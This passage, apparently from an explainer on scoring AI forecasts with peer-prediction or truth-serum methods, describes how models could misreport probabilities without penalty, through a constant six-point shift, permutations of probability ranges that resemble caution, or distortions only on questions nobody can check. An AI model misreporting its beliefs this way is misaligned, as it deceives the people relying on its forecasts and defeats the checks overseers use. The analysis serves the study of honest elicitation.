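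Qiu and colleagues' formula could apply to probabilities, because an expert that reads one model's forecast of 30% can think it more likely that another model will give a similar one. But like developers who all shade their answers to the truth serum, models that all subtract six points would lose nothing, because an expert that knows about the shift learns as much from each forecast as before.

If there are only two possible answers, a model can misreport without losing information only by always swapping them, which is easy to notice. If it reports one of ten probability ranges instead, there are over 3.6 million ways to match reports to beliefs without losing information, and some of them look like ordinary caution. A developer could detect a constant six-point shift by checking forecasts against known outcomes. But that would again rely on known answers, and a model might shift its forecasts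 only on questions that nobody can check.
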